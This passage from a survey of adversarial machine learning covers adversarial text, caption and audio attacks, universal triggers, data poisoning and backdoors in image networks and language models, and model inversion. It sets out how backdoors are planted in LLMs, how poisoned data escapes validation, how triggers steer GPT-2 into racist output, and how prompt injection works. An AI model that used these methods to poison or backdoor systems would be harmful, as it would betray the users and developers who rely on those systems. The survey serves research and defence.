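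To replace a word, the attack first finds the word's eight nearest neighbours in an embedding that earlier researchers had adjusted so that neighbours are synonyms. Without this adjustment, opposites such as "good" and "bad" would also be close together. A language model then selects the four neighbours that best fit the surrounding text, and the attack uses the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

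The algorithm begins with 60 versions of a review, each with one word replaced. If none of them fools the classifier, the algorithm picks pairs of versions, favoring those to which the classifier assigns a higher probability of the wrong label. For each pair, it takes each word at random from one version or the other, makes another replacement and adds the result to the next generation. A run lasts up to 20 generations, or roughly 6,000 queries.

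The main target was an LSTM that classified film reviews with 90% test accuracy. The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 test reviews that the network had labelled correctly, and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Replacing words one after another, without combining altered versions of a review, succeeded on only 52%. In one example, the attack replaced words including "terrible" with "horrific" and "kids" with "youngsters", and the label changed from negative with 78% confidence to positive with about 60%. These results are stronger evidence than those of 2016 because the network had not trained on the attacked reviews.

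A second target was a network that classified whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. It summed the word embeddings of each sentence and passed the sums through fully connected layers, so it was not recurrent. The attack succeeded on 70% of 500 examples, although the sentences it could alter had only nine words on average.

Synonym search became a standard test. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library for attacks on language models, includes it as a ready-made attack. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) still develops the same approach.

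### Adding a distracting sentence

Another way around the problem of meaning is to leave the original text alone and add something irrelevant. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models that answer a question by selecting a passage from a Wikipedia paragraph. Their main method, AddSent, builds an extra sentence in four steps:

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
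2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have people correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

AddSent puts the sentence at the end of the paragraph. If step 4 leaves several versions, it tries each and keeps the one that leads to the model's worst answer.

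The researchers developed the method on two systems, Match-LSTM and BiDAF. Both rely mainly on LSTMs, though BiDAF also has a small convolutional layer that processes the spelling of words. Across all 16 models they tested, the average F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. A simple logistic regression also fell, from 50.4% to 23.2%, so the weakness was not specific to recurrent networks. When the four main models failed, their answers came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

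A second method, AddAny, adds a sequence of words that need not be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and repeatedly replaces each with the candidate that most lowers the model's expected score. The candidates are common words and words from the question. This reduced the average F1 score of the four main models to 6.7%. But AddAny can take thousands of queries per example, and its word sequences transferred to other models less well than AddSent's sentences.

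Jia and Liang point out that reading-comprehension models have the opposite flaw from image classifiers, which are too sensitive to changes that don't matter. The reading-comprehension models are too stable and don't react to differences that do matter, such as the one between ABC and NBC. They seem to look for words from the question near an answer of the right type.

Retraining BiDAF on paragraphs with added distracting sentences raised its score on AddSent from 34.8% to 70.4%. But the retrained model scored only 39.2% when the researchers moved the added sentence to the beginning and used different fake answers. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) found that gradient-based adversarial training improved the ordinary accuracy of BERT, a later transformer model, but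 added little resistance to distracting sentences.

### Whether people still understood the text

Several of the teams checked their altered texts on people. The table shows how people performed on the original and altered versions.

| Attack | What people judged | Original text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Topic of a news article (median accuracy) | 87.49% | 85.71% |
| Imitation of HotFlip | Whether a toxic comment is toxic | 89.8% | 87.6% |
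| Synonym search | Whether a film review is positive | not reported | 92.3% |
| One distracting sentence, chosen at random | Answer to a question (F1) | 92.6% | 89.2% |

In the three tests that compared people's accuracy on original and altered inputs, it fell by only a few points, so most of the models' errors were real. The figure for synonym search is harder to interpret because Alzantot and colleagues did not report how often their 20 volunteers judged the original reviews correctly. Some original reviews may have been ambiguous, or the synonyms may have changed the tone of a few.

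None of these tests shows that the changes were invisible. Alzantot and colleagues also asked the volunteers to rate how different each altered review was from its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, close to the middle of the scale, although they describe the perceived difference as small. A reader would also notice a capital P at the end of "mood". Visible changes may not matter to an abusive commenter or a spammer, whose message only has to remain readable.

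The norms used to measure changes to images are little help in measuring changes to text. Wang and colleagues observe that two texts can each differ from an original by one word, and so have the same L0 distance from it, even though one keeps the original's meaning and the other reverses it.

### An altered image that dictates a caption

A captioning system uses a convolutional network to turn a photograph into a list of features and a recurrent network to write a description from them one word at a time. An attacker can control the description by altering the photograph's pixels in small steps. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked Show-and-Tell, which pairs Inception v3 with an LSTM.

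They adapted Carlini and Wagner's image attack by adding up a loss over all the words of the desired caption:

loss = Σₜ max( max over k ≠ Sₜ of zₜ(k) − zₜ(Sₜ), −ε ).

Here Sₜ is the desired word at position t, and zₜ(k) is the LSTM's score for word k at that position. The margin ε works like κ in the image attack, letting the optimizer concentrate on the words that are still wrong. To compute each term, the attack feeds the LSTM the earlier words of the desired caption.

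The researchers altered 1,000 photographs and took each target caption from the system's caption for another picture, which ensured that the system could produce it. In 95.8% of cases, the system gave the altered image exactly the target caption. It captioned one photograph of a stop sign, with no visible change, "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed".

Fooling the convolutional network alone was much less effective. Two standard attacks changed Inception v3's label to the target class every time, but a word related to that class appeared in only 22.4% of the captions for one attack and 34.5% for the other. The rates were this low even though the test was easier than matching a full caption and the researchers had allowed larger changes to the images. The recurrent network generates the caption from the convolutional network's internal features instead of its final label, and an attack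 on the label doesn't necessarily change those features in a way that affects the caption.

Chen and colleagues describe their images as highly transferable to a second captioning system, but transfer required much more distortion. In the setting where the images transferred best, the average L2 distortion was 21.8, about ten times as large as in the main experiment.

Captioning attacks remained a small field for several years. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) still found them less popular than attacks on other vision tasks. Recent attacks on vision-language models resemble captioning attacks in that they change an image to control text, but they target an image encoder's representation and transfer from there.

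### Making a speech recognizer hear another sentence

A speech recognizer must produce a whole sentence, and an attacker usually wants a particular phrase, since changing "sentence" to "sentense" gains little. Earlier attacks had either created new sounds that a recognizer interpreted as commands, somewhat like fooling images, or changed existing speech only into phrases that sounded similar. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that an attacker with the weights could alter any recording so that the recognizer transcribed it as any chosen phrase.

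They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which is built on LSTMs. It divides each second of sound into 50 frames and, for each frame, outputs a probability for each letter, the space and a blank symbol. It gets the text by merging repeated symbols and then removing the blanks, so many symbol sequences produce the same phrase.

The network's usual loss, called CTC, adds up the probabilities of all the frame-by-frame sequences that produce a given text. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the letter "a" has a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4. The text "a" can arise from "a" twice, "a" then blank, or blank then "a". Its probability is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84, and the loss is −ln 0.84 ≈ 0.17. This sum is differentiable, so the attack can use gradients to adjust the recording toward the desired phrase without deciding in advance when each letter should occur.

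The attack solves

minimize ‖δ‖² + c · CTC(x + δ, t), with the loudness of δ at most τ,

where x is the recording, δ is the added sound and t is the desired phrase. Each time it succeeds, it lowers τ and tries again. The gradient also has to pass through the step that converts the sound wave into frequencies, which earlier researchers had found difficult.

Carlini and Wagner tested 100 recordings with ten target phrases each, and every attempt succeeded. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about 2.8% as high. They compare this to the difference between background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. At the loud end of the 95% range, the added sound was only 15 decibels quieter, with a peak about 18% as high as the recording's. Each example took about an hour to generate on one graphics processor.

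The researchers could also alter classical music so that the recognizer transcribed it as a sentence, with changes that averaged 20 decibels below the music. Hiding speech was easier, and changes more than 45 decibels below the original made the recognizer output nothing.

A single step with the fast gradient sign method could cause transcription errors but could not produce a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first, then levelled off. Carlini and Wagner took this as preliminary evidence that the linearity explanation for adversarial images doesn't hold for sound. Their result is a fair objection to relying on linearity alone, but single steps also do badly at targeted attacks on images.

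None of the examples survived being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, so the attack required direct access to the audio file. The researchers created versions that withstood added noise by optimizing over many random variations, as in the turtle experiment, but these needed changes about 10 decibels louder. Versions that withstood MP3 compression needed changes about 15 decibels louder.

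### From character swaps to universal triggers

HotFlip has the clearest line of descent of any attack in this group. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, explicitly adapted it to find a short sequence of words that fools a model when added to any input. They call this sequence a universal trigger. (It requires no tampering with training, unlike the trigger of a backdoor.)

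For each position in the trigger, the search chooses the replacement that minimizes

(e′ − e) · ∇L,

where e is the embedding of the current token, e′ is the embedding of a possible replacement and ∇L is the gradient of the loss for the attacker's target, averaged over a batch of inputs. This is HotFlip's estimate with embeddings in place of characters. The search replaces tokens repeatedly and uses a beam search to compare the best candidates.

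Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive film reviews lowered an LSTM classifier's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. The researchers had excluded words that carry an obvious opinion, such as "amazing", which avoids the problem with "Excellent" in the 2016 attack. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes nonsensical phrases like this one to the search updating each token separately.

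Some triggers exploited patterns in the training data. In a task that required judging whether one sentence follows from another, adding the word "nobody" made one model label 99.43% of true entailments as contradictions. "Nobody" was also the word most strongly associated with contradictions in the training set. This is less clearly an attack, since adding "nobody" to a sentence may change its meaning.

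The method also worked on GPT-2, a transformer that generates text. A six-token trigger led the smallest version to produce explicitly racist statements in 63% of 100 samples, and a larger version did so in 58%. Later automated searches for prompts that make chat models misbehave also rank token swaps by their gradients and test the most promising ones.

### Why prompt injection has no close ancestor here

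In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other document that a language model reads for a user, and the model may follow them instead of the user's. The recurrent networks of 2016 to 2018 were not vulnerable to this because they did not follow instructions. A review classifier could output only one of its labels, and a translation system simply translated any instructions in the source text.

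Attacks on reading comprehension models most closely resemble prompt injection, because the attacker also adds text to a document that the model will use. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker modifying a web page to make a search engine or home assistant give offensive answers. Their triggers made BiDAF return a chosen phrase for 31.6% of "why" questions and nearly half of "who", "when" and "where" questions. But the phrase had to be part of the added text, and the model selected it because the surrounding words made it look like the right type of answer. An injected instruction can make a model reveal private data or use a tool, and the attacker can write it in plain language without searching for unusual words.

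## Poisoned training data and backdoored networks

The attacks described so far change only the inputs to a trained convolutional or recurrent network, but an attacker who can influence training can change the network itself. Researchers also plant made-up text, called canaries, in training data, but only to measure what a model memorizes. People often confuse three kinds of attack on training, which differ in the attacker's goal.

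| What the attacker wants | Model's behaviour on ordinary inputs | What the attacker does after training |
|---|---|---|
| Lower overall accuracy | Many errors | Nothing |
| A wrong answer for one chosen input | Normal, except on that input | Nothing |
| A backdoor | Normal | Adds the trigger to an input |

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) give the example of a retailer who wants a company's spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit that email, so neither evasion nor a backdoor would help, and ruining the whole filter would alert its owner. But the retailer can get messages into the filter's training data by emailing people at the company.

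### Poisoning that lowers accuracy

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked support vector machines in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single poisoned example could raise the error rate on MNIST digits to between 15% and 20%. The attacker's problem has two levels:

choose the poison P to maximize loss(V, w*), where w* minimizes the training loss on T ∪ P.

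T is the clean training set, V is a separate set of clean examples, and w* stands for the weights that training produces. Every change to the poison changes w*, so the attacker has to account for the whole training process.

A classifier with one input shows how poisoning works. Suppose it places its boundary halfway between the averages of the two classes. If class A has training examples at 1, 2 and 3 and class B has them at 7, 8 and 9, the averages are 2 and 8 and the boundary is at 5. An attacker adds one example at 22 with the label A. The average of A rises to 7 and the boundary to 7.5, so the classifier now mislabels the B example at 7. The attacker can easily work out where to place the added example, because moving it by one unit moves the boundary by one eighth of a unit.

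A neural network's weights come from thousands of gradient steps, and no formula gives them directly. Earlier attacks replaced training with equations that hold at its solution, which is practical for support vector machines and logistic regression but requires too much computation for deep networks. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) instead applied the chain rule to the training process. Their method runs training backwards and reconstructs the earlier weights, because storing them all would take too much memory. They describe it as the first poisoning attack that could target deep networks without a surrogate model.

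The attack could be computed, but it was not very effective. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports that early methods of this type did not work on deep networks, and that Muñoz-González and colleagues themselves concluded that neural networks were more resilient to poisoning than other learning algorithms.

### One chosen image, with honest labels

An attacker who controls the labels can make a network misclassify a particular image by adding that image to the training set with the wrong label and relying on overfitting. This fails if someone checks the labels. A clean-label attack instead uses poisoned images whose labels look correct to a person.

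In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) developed a way to estimate how much each training example contributes to a prediction. They used it to find invisible changes to training images that altered the network's answer on a chosen test image. Shafahi and colleagues reported that this attack succeeded 57% of the time on photographs of dogs and fish, and they achieved 100% on the same task with a simpler method.

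Suppose the attacker wants a network to label a particular photograph of a fish, t, as a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, b, and computes the poison

p = the image x that minimizes ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f(x) is the input to the network's last layer. The β term keeps the poison looking like the dog in b, so an annotator will label it "dog". The other term makes it resemble the fish as far as the last layer is concerned. When training fits the label "dog" to the poison, the decision boundary moves, and the fish usually ends up on the dog side with it.

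Shafahi and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, retraining only the last layer on 900 photographs of each class. The attack succeeded with one poisoned image in all 1,099 trials, and it lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The conditions favoured the attack, because the retrained layer had more weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801) and so was certain to fit the poisoned image.

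The attack was much weaker when the victim retrained every layer of a small AlexNet. The earlier layers adjusted so that the network again represented the poisoned images like others of their own class, and the decision boundary hardly moved. The attack reached success rates of up to 60% with about 50 poisoned images, each carrying a faint watermark of the target.

Attackers initially needed the network's weights to compute the poison. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) removed this requirement by making poisons that transferred to unknown networks. *MetaPoison* then demonstrated the first successful clean-label attack on networks that the victim trained from scratch.

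### How BadNets plants a backdoor

Gu and colleagues called networks with backdoors BadNets and considered two ways a customer might acquire one. In outsourced training, the customer sends training data and a network design to a company, which returns the trained weights. The customer accepts the network if it is accurate enough on a validation set of labelled examples that the company has never seen. In transfer learning, the customer starts from a network in a public collection.

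The attacker controls the training in both cases but can't add layers to the design. A separate network that detected the trigger and overruled the original would be easy to build, but the customer would notice it. The attacker therefore has to find weights that make the ordinary design do both jobs:

1. Choose a trigger, such as a bright pixel in one corner, and the label it should produce.
2. Copy a random selection of training images, add the trigger to the copies and give them the chosen label.
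3. Add the copies to the training set and train the network on everything.
4. If the training error doesn't settle, adjust the step size or the number of images per batch.

Gu and colleagues began with a convolutional network that misclassified 0.50% of MNIST digits. They used a single bright pixel as the trigger and tried all 90 ways of making the network label one digit as another. The backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger, and the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

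In a harder test, the network was trained to label any digit with the trigger as the next digit up. It did so on more than 99% of images with the trigger and misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, slightly fewer than the network without a backdoor. Some of its first-layer filters were dedicated to detecting the trigger. The attack still worked when images with the trigger made up only 10% of the training set.

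### A sticker on a stop sign, and Swedish signs

The next target was a Faster R-CNN object detector trained on 8,612 images to distinguish stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were stickers the size of a Post-it note, meant to make the detector classify stop signs as speed limit signs. Unlike stickers that fool networks without a backdoor, these could have any design the attacker chose.

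| Trigger | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | — |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The paper reports that accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. This is true of the yellow square and flower backdoors, but the bomb backdoor lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. All three also made the network noticeably worse at recognizing speed limit signs. The researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

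To test whether the backdoor survives transfer learning, Gu and colleagues adapted the backdoored American network to five classes of Swedish signs, as a customer who downloaded it might. They kept the convolutional layers and retrained the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The resulting network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network adapted from a clean American one scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on signs with the trigger. The backdoor had survived, although the attacker could no longer choose which wrong label the network gave.

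The 25% drop the paper is known for required an extra step, in which the researchers found the neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20 before handing over the American network. Accuracy on Swedish signs with the trigger then fell to 45.1%, about 25 percentage points below the network without the backdoor on the same images. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. The paper describes this drop as 3%, but by its own figures it is 4.4 points.

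Distributing such a network would not have been difficult. Anyone could edit the wiki page that listed the Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular collection of trained networks at the time. Twenty-two of the linked entries had no checksum, a short code that lets users verify that a file is unaltered. One popular network had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on it mentioned the problem.

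### Why validation does not reveal a backdoor

A validation set measures accuracy on ordinary inputs, which don't contain the trigger. A backdoored network can give the same answers as a network without the backdoor on every clean image and differ only when the trigger is present, so adding more clean images would not tell them apart. Validation can catch poisoning that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack that made a network misclassify one class 99% of the time, which any validation set containing that class would expose.

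The customer can't simply try out triggers either. A black-and-white patch of 3 × 3 pixels has 512 possible patterns and 676 possible positions in an MNIST image, so there are 346,112 possible triggers of this size and type alone. A backdoor may have side effects on clean images, such as the 12-point drop in accuracy on clean speed limit signs in the network trained with the bomb trigger. But a customer who has outsourced the training usually has no network without a backdoor for comparison.

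### Backdoors from a few dozen images, or without training data

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the entire training process. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, such as a dishonest employee, who knows nothing about the model or the rest of the training data and can only add a few labelled images. They attacked face recognition networks trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

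The easiest backdoor worked for a single face. The attacker made five copies of one photograph with slight random noise added, labelled them with another person's name and put them in the training set. In all ten trials, the trained network gave that name to the original photograph and to every new noisy copy.

A backdoor that anyone could trigger by wearing a certain pair of glasses took more poisoned images. With 57 of them, digitally added purple sunglasses worked about 90% of the time, and accuracy on clean faces did not change. The attacker could also make the glasses hard to see in the training images by blending them in at only 20% strength, then use them at full strength later. Success depended on the choice of trigger, and 57 images with large black-framed glasses at 20% strength gave a success rate of only 7.25%.

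The 57 poisoned images were less than 0.01% of the training set. But the set had about 470 images per person on average, so they would make up roughly a tenth of the images labeled with the target's name.

Real glasses worked less reliably. Five people posed in ordinary sunglasses, and 40 poisoned images were enough to make the network misidentify two of them in every photograph. For the other three, even 200 were not enough to do so every time. Attackers could buy these glasses in a shop and share them, unlike the printed frames of 2016, each of which worked for one face.

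Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, started from a finished network that someone else had published without its training data. Liu and colleagues had already released the work as a technical report in 2017. Their attacker downloads the network, adds a backdoor and republishes it:

1. Choose the shape and position of the trigger, and pick a neuron inside the network with strong connections to the layer before it.
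2. Use gradients to find the pixel values within that shape that activate the neuron most strongly.
3. Make substitute training data by adjusting an average face until the network confidently gives it a certain name, and repeat this for every name.
4. Retrain the later layers on these images, both with their own labels and with the trigger and the attacker's label.

In a face recognition network, this produced a logo-shaped trigger that covered 7% of the image. When faces carried the trigger, the network gave the attacker's chosen name to 95.5% of those from its original data and 100% of others. Its accuracy on clean images fell by 2.6 percentage points. Liu and colleagues write that the attack takes less than a day even for very complex networks, but the times they list for the attack on this network add up to about three and a half days.

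They also put backdoors into four other networks, which recognized speech, estimated age, classified sentences and steered a simulated car. A roadside billboard made the car leave the track.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker needs to know | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | The whole training process | The training data and network design | Freely chosen |
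| Chen and colleagues | A few dozen training images | Nothing about the model or other data | Freely chosen, but some work better |
| Liu and colleagues | A published network | Its weights | Shape chosen, pattern computed |

### Early detection methods

Chen and colleagues tried some simple defences against their attack. Counting the images per person did not help, because the numbers already varied widely. Discarding the 5% of images furthest from the average image removed none of the poisoned ones.

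Liu and colleagues suggested looking at a network's mistakes on clean images. Their unaltered face recognition network spread its errors almost evenly over the possible names, while the attacker's chosen name stood out among the altered network's errors. A customer can therefore get a clue from a validation set by examining which wrong answers the network gives. This wouldn't work for a backdoor that produces random wrong labels, a kind that Gu and colleagues had also built.

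*Neural Cleanse* tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network give that label to any image. A backdoor provides a shortcut to its target label, so an unusually small pattern suggests that the label has been targeted. The defender needs no poisoned images, but does need some correctly labelled ones. The method can't find a clean-label attack on one chosen image, because such an attack has no trigger.

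Other methods look for statistical traces of a backdoor in the network's weights or internal responses. *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019) describes a backdoor that two such methods from 2018 could not detect, because neither the weights nor the responses differed noticeably from those of a clean network. The backdoor was less reliable than the earlier ones, and in VGG16 it produced the attacker's label as the top answer only about half the time.

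### Backdoors in LSTM networks

Backdoors in recurrent networks came later. In July 2018, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues put a backdoor into an LSTM that predicts the next word as a user types. When the user entered the start of a certain sentence, the network suggested the attacker's chosen ending.

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, attacked a film review classifier with the trigger "I watched this 3D movie", which reads like an ordinary remark. They inserted it at random points in negative reviews, relabelled these as positive and added them to 10,000 training reviews. Because the position varied during training, the trigger worked anywhere in a review, so the attacker could put it where it made sense. The table shows how often the trigger made the network label negative reviews as positive.

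| Length of trigger | 50 poisoned reviews | 100 poisoned reviews | 200 poisoned reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 57.5% | 82.0% | 96.8% |
| 10 words | 72.6% | 90.3% | 98.2% |
| 15 words | 78.4% | 95.5% | 98.3% |

The 95% success rate with 1% poisoned data given in the paper's summary applies only to the longest trigger. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed within about one percentage point of the original 84.5%.

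*Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) proposes a defence that finds and removes poisoned texts by examining changes in the LSTM's internal values. It doesn't require a trusted set of clean examples, but the defender needs the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a finished network doesn't have.

### Was Tay poisoned?

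Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay is the best-known supposed case of poisoning outside a laboratory. Biggio and Roli call it poisoning, which is correct to the extent that Tay learned its racist messages from its users. But in some of its offensive posts, Tay was repeating a user's words on request. Repeating a sentence requires no learning, so those posts did not result from poisoning.

Without a detailed public account of how Tay learned, outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed. The incident most resembles poisoning that makes a system useless, since Microsoft had to shut Tay down. It was certainly not a backdoor, because Tay's behaviour was obvious and needed no secret trigger.

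### Flaws in the software itself

An attacker may be able to exploit ordinary programming errors in the software that runs a network, without influencing its training or exploiting the network's own errors. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, found dozens of such programming errors in the software behind applications built with Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. Fifteen received numbers in the public register of software vulnerabilities, all in packages that the three frameworks relied on, such as the image library OpenCV. Some let a malformed file crash or hang a program, and others could let an attacker overwrite the classifier's answer in memory. With one malformed image, the researchers gained remote control of a computer running a sample Caffe classifier. Retraining the network would not fix such a flaw. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in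 *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, later studied recorded flaws in five tools, including TensorFlow and PyTorch, and concluded that they are harder to detect and fix than flaws in traditional software.

### About 250 documents for a language model

Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after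 the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The same number may have been enough because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

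The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned the chat model Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only if they contained a trigger. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The experiments don't show whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or whether a harmful backdoor planted at this early stage would survive later safety training.

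Souly and colleagues reuse a method from the 2017 attack on face recognition, which they cite as a source for the idea of a backdoor attack. In both, the attacker adds a small number of examples that pair a trigger with the desired output. The 2017 work also reported the number of poisoned examples instead of a percentage, but it used a single training set, so it couldn't show whether the number or the percentage matters.

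### When clean data strengthen the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

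Longer training did not explain the result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many produced at most 4% German.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model that predicts German with a strength of 3a + b, where a is the weight on the number task and b is the weight on the name Michael. The task counts three times as much because it takes up most of each example. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so training on these examples alone requires only that 3a + b = 1. A penalty on large weights favours a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so mentioning Michael in an unrelated question has little effect. Clean examples contain the task without the name and have no connection with German, so adding them also requires 3a = 0. The only solution is then a = 0 and b = 1, which makes the name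 a trigger.

The researchers found the same effect in an image classifier much like those in BadNets. They trained a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7, together with correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

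This is compatible with the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, because Souly and colleagues always mixed the poison with clean text, which may have supplied the necessary contrast. The need for contrast is a problem for anyone who checks a data set by training a model on it by itself. A developer who tested the 5,000 number lists this way would have seen no German and might have added them to a larger collection, where they would create the backdoor.

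## What trained networks reveal about their training data

Privacy attacks try to extract information about a network's training data, whereas poisoning uses that data to put information into the network. To see how the three main kinds of leak differ, suppose a clinic's files contain the line "Maria Silva, 61, warfarin 5 mg a day, marker G, insurance number 281265017". Warfarin is a blood thinner whose safe dose depends partly on a patient's genes.

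| Leak | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | Maria's age and dose, and a model that predicts doses | Whether she carries marker G |
| Membership inference | Her complete record | Whether the record was in the training data, and so whether she was a patient |
| Unintended memorization | The words "Maria Silva" and access to a text model trained on the files | Her insurance number |

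Inversion can work even if the clinic didn't train the network on Maria's record, because the link between the marker and the dose holds for everyone. The other two leaks concern the training data itself. Memorization is unintended when the network retains a rare detail, such as an insurance number, that doesn't help its task.

### Reconstructing a face from a name

In 2014, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues used a model that predicts warfarin doses to infer patients' genetic markers. They tried every possible value of the marker and favoured values that were common and made the predicted dose match the patient's real dose. Trying every possibility is impossible for a photograph with about 10,000 pixels.

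In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used gradients instead. Their targets were networks that recognized 40 people, with seven training photographs of each. To reconstruct the face behind a name, the attack starts with a blank image x and repeats

x ← x − λ · ∇c(x), where c(x) = 1 − f(x).

Here f(x) is the probability the network assigns to the name, and λ is the step size. Each step changes the pixels to raise this probability.

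Workers hired online saw the results and had to pick the person out of five photographs or answer that the person was not there. For the simplest network, which had no hidden layers, they were right 75% of the time overall. When the person was among the photographs, they chose correctly up to 87% of the time. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The other two networks had hidden layers and produced blurrier faces that were harder to identify, and none of the three was convolutional.

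An attack that used the weights of the simplest network took 1.4 seconds. An attacker who can only query a network has to estimate the gradient pixel by pixel, which takes about 20,600 queries per step. The researchers calculated that this would take 50 to 80 days per face for the networks with hidden layers. Rounding the output probabilities to the nearest 0.05 made the faces unrecognizable, but the researchers did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding.

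Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, objected that model inversion produces an average of a whole class, never a training image. In face recognition, the average is recognizable only because each class is one person. When they inverted a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the images for classes such as "cat" and "airplane" were unrecognizable.

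If an attacker can use model inversion to get a recognizable face from a name alone, that person has lost some privacy even though no single photograph has leaked. A more serious limitation of the attack is that changing an image to raise the network's confidence that it shows the person can produce a fooling image, which the network accepts but people would not recognize as a face. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) reported that inversion had so far succeeded only on simple models. Its attack used public images to train a second network to generate realistic images, then searched only among that network's outputs. This improved identification by about 75% over earlier attacks on a modern face recognizer, although some of the realism must come from the public images.

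Shokri and colleagues also argued that inversion works equally well on people outside the training data. This was nearly true of the warfarin model, where the attack was only 4% more accurate for people in the training data, but not of a decision tree that Fredrikson and colleagues downloaded from BigML. The tree was trained on a survey that asked 332 people, among other things, whether they had ever cheated on a partner, and it listed how many respondents had followed each branch. Using these counts and each person's other answers, the attack identified about 12 of the 57 people who had admitted cheating, with no false positives. When the researchers trained similar trees on half of the respondents, the attack was far less precise for the other half.

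### Membership inference with shadow models

Membership in a training set can be sensitive in itself. If every record in the set comes from someone with a certain disease, anyone who learns that Maria's record is in it also learns that she has the disease.

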